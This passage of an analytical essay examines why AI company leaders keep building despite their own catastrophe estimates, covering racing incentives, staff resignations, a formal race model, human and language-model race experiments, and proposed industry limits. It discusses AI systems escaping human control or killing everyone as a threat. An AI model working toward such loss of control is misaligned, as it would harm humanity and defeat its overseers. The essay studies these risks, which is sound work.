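| Elon Musk, xAI | By June 2025 | Up to a 20% chance that AI destroys the world | Axios |
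| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | Optimistic, but the underlying risk is "actually pretty high" | Axios |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2026 | The question is who gets to use superintelligence, not whether it arrives | SmarterX |
| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | By September 2026 | Doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Axios |

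LeCun is the best example of an optimistic builder, but he has argued with AI safety researchers for years, so he has at least heard their case.

Amodei's 25 percent estimate is for AI in general, including disasters that other companies' systems or malicious users might cause, and not for Anthropic's systems alone. In July 2023 he had put the chance of AI going wrong at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to Fortune (2023). He may have grown more worried or answered a slightly different question.

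In September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted two colleagues who backed him. Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

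So these companies are not building simply because their leaders think the risk is tiny. But a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent may still be far too hopeful. If the true figure is 80 percent, that leader overestimates the chance of avoiding it by 55 percentage points.

People also disagree about whether these leaders mean what they say. Critics told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract rules that suit large companies. Coxon claimed that executives instead soften their language in the press and are more frightened in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had less to gain from exaggerating than most. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some leaders accept the arguments without really feeling them. If so, their stated odds are a poor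 guide to the beliefs they act on.

### "Better us than them"

Marks said companies keep building because they face commercial pressure and fear "less responsible" competitors, as Beatrice Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). The fear of such competitors dates back to the companies' founding. When OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015, they wrote that a leading research institution should be able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Some of its staff later left to found Anthropic. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that they had thought the technology would be so significant that "we really needed to get it right".

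A company can accept this argument while thinking that its own system will probably fail. Suppose safe AI is worth 1, a catastrophe is worth 0, and a world without highly capable AI is worth 0.9. A company believes that if it stays out, a rival will build the system with probability q, and that the rival would succeed with probability r. Staying out is then worth

q × r + (1 − q) × 0.9

If q is 0.95 and r is 0.2, staying out is worth 0.235. A company that gives itself a 30 percent chance of success would then rather build the system itself, even though it thinks a catastrophe is 70 percent likely. It only has to believe that its chance of success is higher than its rival's and that the rival is nearly certain to go ahead. If it put q below about 0.86, it would do better to stay out.

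The company can therefore go wrong in two ways that have little to do with overestimating its own chances. It may be too sure that someone else will build the system, or it may underrate its rival, a mistake called overplacement. If the rival's true chance is 40 percent, staying out is worth 0.425, so the company should not have built, even though it was exactly right about itself. The business owners in Cooper's survey seem to have overplaced themselves, whereas Moore and Healy's quiz-takers tended to underrate themselves relative to others on hard tasks.

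Coxon described a belief at Anthropic that no rival would act as responsibly, and at most one company can be right to believe this about itself. According to Fortune (2025), Amodei has called it an "outrageous lie" to say he thinks only he can build AI safely. The two statements are compatible, because someone can think rivals are able to build safe AI but less likely to do so.

Almost every AI company can truthfully make a weaker version of the argument, which is that a less careful rival exists. If five companies differ in how careful they are, this is true for four of them. But the least careful company would not necessarily replace one that dropped out. If Anthropic closed, its customers and staff might go mostly to the next most careful company, in which case the loss in safety would be small.

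Outside ratings suggest that some companies are more careful than others. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ in its AI Safety Index, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta a D each. None scored above a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe from highly capable AI. A company could therefore be right that it is more careful than its rivals and still be badly prepared. The institute had called for a pause in AI development, so it was not a neutral judge, but it had no obvious reason to favor one company over another.

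The argument also implies that a company that builds only because it is more careful than the others should help a rival that turns out to be more careful still, though companies rarely mention this obligation. OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter, to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first and to assist it instead. No leading company has yet stepped aside for another on these grounds.

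Some builders don't claim to be safer. Musk said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet on AI until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He thought the result would most likely be good, but said he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't. Yudkowsky and Soares also quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, asking whether it would be so bad if AI systems killed everyone and replaced us. People who hold such views could build AI even with an accurate estimate of the danger.

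### Inventors who harmed themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares think the "someone else will do it" explanation is partly true but overdone. They put more weight on ordinary human error, and point out that inventors have often harmed themselves with their own work. Max Valier built rocket-powered vehicles in the 1920s and died when one of his engines exploded in 1930. Thomas Midgley gave himself lead poisoning with a product he insisted was safe. Isaac Newton made himself ill with mercury in his alchemy experiments. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics and a smoker, argued that the evidence did not prove smoking causes lung cancer, and later died of colon cancer.

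These examples are weaker than they look. Yudkowsky and Soares write that long-term smokers get colon cancer 39 percent more often than non-smokers. On that figure, the chance that smoking caused Fisher's cancer is 0.39 ÷ 1.39, or about 28 percent. Valier may have known that his rockets were dangerous and accepted the risk. A list of inventors who came to harm also leaves out the many who didn't, so it can't show how common such mistakes are. These men were also among the best-informed people in their fields, so their cases are better evidence that experts can make such mistakes than that ignorance makes people confident.

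The essay's example of anesthesia is more useful. From the 1950s, anesthesia killed between 1 and 10 of every 10,000 patients for more than two decades. Doctors later cut the death rate about a hundredfold, largely by adopting simple monitoring standards. They had studied the problem extensively before then, so they didn't lack information. More likely, they had grown used to a death rate that looked low compared with the other risks of surgery.

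Something similar may have happened in AI, where people calmly discuss a 10 or 20 percent chance of catastrophe. Engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei's 25 percent is 25,000 times that limit. He can reply that if an engineer refuses to build a bridge, nobody else will put up a worse one, whereas a rival may well build the AI if he doesn't.

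### Does building AI make people better informed?

Yudkowsky and Soares write that people who understood the threat from superintelligence did not start AI companies. Nobody can test this claim if starting a company counts as proof of not understanding the threat. The companies hold almost the opposite view, that people come to understand AI by building it.

After Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching human-level AI and that "empirical understanding" could help show the way. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* took them to mean that the best time to test safety is while developing a real product. OpenAI has since argued that such research could also help the world decide whether the field should slow down. In a 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic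 made the related argument that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers need such systems to study.

They have a point, since Leike became more worried and then more hopeful because of tests on Anthropic's own models, some of which an outsider could not have run. OpenAI learned about the gaps in its monitoring by running thousands of agents. But both cases concern today's systems, and experience with those does not guarantee good judgment about much more capable ones. Marks says that after years of hands-on work at several companies, researchers still have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

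The need for hands-on research is also a reason to give safety researchers access to powerful models, but it doesn't explain why several companies must each race to build the next one.

If building does inform people, the views of Anthropic's staff are a problem for the claim about builders. Many of them know a great deal about AI safety and are worried, which fits the idea that knowledge lowers estimates of success. But they have kept building, even though, under the selection argument, their worry should have kept them out.

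### When worried staff leave

Selection could still happen inside a company, if worried people resign and hopeful ones stay. Suppose a company has 100 researchers. Eighty put the chance of a safe result at 80 percent and twenty put it at 40 percent, so the average is 72 percent. The average rises to about 76 percent if ten of the worried researchers leave, and to 80 percent if all twenty leave, even though nobody has changed their mind.

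By June 2025, at least ten people had left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, according to Axios's count in OODA Loop's *Behind the Curtain*. The companies employ thousands, so ten resignations would hardly change the average view among staff. The departures could matter more if the people who left had led safety teams or could have stopped a project, as Leike and Sutskever perhaps could have.

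The departures from OpenAI in 2021 had a different and bigger effect, because some of the people who left founded Anthropic, so there were then two builders instead of one. Fortune (2023) reported that several people left because of "cultural and strategic shifts" and that many of them had worked on safety. Coxon, who worked at both companies, said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" while Anthropic's understand the risks well. We would expect this difference if worried people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but Coxon was giving his own impression, and he was angry with both companies.

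Many worried employees don't leave. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Unvested shares give them a reason to stay, and so does the belief that a company is safer with them in it. Worried people sometimes join, too. In September Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board and safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quoted him as expecting humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if companies build it without better alignment.

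If worried people tended to leave early, senior staff should be the most hopeful, but Marks reports the reverse. However, he works at Anthropic, where some of the most senior people are founders who had already left OpenAI. No company has published its staff's estimates before and after a wave of resignations. An anonymous yearly survey that included people who had just resigned would show whether those who stay are more optimistic.

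### How a race lowers safety

The "better us than them" argument assumes that joining the race doesn't make anyone less careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple model to show why it might. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

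score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't mind who succeeds if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.4 and 1.1, and e is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 1.1, which its rival can match only by dropping every precaution. If the leader were any more careful, its rival could overtake it. So the leader chooses 0.3, wins, and causes a disaster 70 percent of the time. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e were 0.5, the leader could choose 0.6, because its rival would no longer be willing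 to drop every precaution to win.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations: teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), they know only their own, or they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
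| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when cutting corners would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Knowing only their own capability can be more dangerous for teams than knowing everyone's. With two teams, µ at 0.5 and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if they know nothing about capabilities, 67 percent if they know everyone's, and 78 percent if they know only their own.

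No team in this model overestimates its chances of building safe AI. Each knows exactly how likely its system is to cause a disaster, and races anyway. Disaster is less likely when teams don't know who is ahead, which is different from not knowing about safety problems. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to this kind of ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores and can try out each other's models, so they have a much better idea of who is ahead.

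The model leaves out a lot, including teams' ability to withdraw or make agreements, and it treats capability as a matter of luck. Most of the risks in the table are higher than the 10 to 25 percent that AI leaders tend to give. Either the real pressure to cut corners is weaker than in these examples, or the leaders underestimate how much racing reduces safety.

Changing the rewards can make the race safer without teaching anyone about AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the race a promise by every company to give away part of any enormous profits. Losing is then less bad, so enmity falls. Suppose the companies with capabilities of 1.4 and 1.1 promise half of their profits to causes they mostly approve of, and consider a donation only 20 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56, and the leader's safety level rises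 from 0.3 to 0.54.

### Races in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how 338 people behaved in a race with known risks. They played in pairs, with each player acting as a company. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, the race had a one in five chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead when it ended won 100 points but might lose everything. The risk of losing everything rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game.

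People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, though the higher risk should have put them off. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 points if the maximum risk was 10 percent, 27 if it was 60 percent and 7 if it was 90 percent. People's willingness to gamble, which the researchers had measured beforehand, also did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han had said in advance that they would test for both effects.

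They then searched the data for other patterns, and the strongest was a response to the rival's last move. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were between 1.8 and 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this was barely statistically significant in one of the two fullest analyses and not significant in the other. This tendency also seems not to apply to players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival.

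Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without one. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, which gave players a reason other than the race to choose it. Still, players knew how much risk they had built up because the game showed them, though some may not have worked out how it affected their expected winnings.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) reports how language models played the same game. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time.

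Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When it played an executive with a high tolerance for risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent).

The models may not have understood the game well enough for us to learn much from their choices. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out the state of the race only 37 percent of the time. Even so, the variation in the models' choices is a reason to doubt that competitive pressure alone determines how a player behaves. Real companies under similar pressure may also behave differently from one another.

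### The proposal for agreed limits

Companies that build mainly because they fear their rivals should welcome a limit that binds everyone, while those that build because they think AI is safe should see it as a needless restriction. In 2026 several leaders asked for limits. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. In July Altman proposed a global body that could guard against "commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In September Amodei told CBS News that "we need to slow down."

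Altman and Brockman went further in a November 30 post, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules, and said OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

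This complaint about competition comes from people who say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, so it is some evidence against the idea that they go ahead because they see little danger. But they have given up nothing for the proposal so far. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Large companies may also like rules that are harder for smaller rivals to meet. And on August 28, ten days after announcing its first pause, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, Nolan reported.

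An agreement would not eliminate overestimation either, because someone would have to decide whether each company's safeguards were adequate. If companies judged their own safeguards, a company that knew of fewer dangers would more easily conclude that it had dealt with them. Published perplexity scores would also show companies how close their rivals are, which can make a race more dangerous unless someone enforces the limit.
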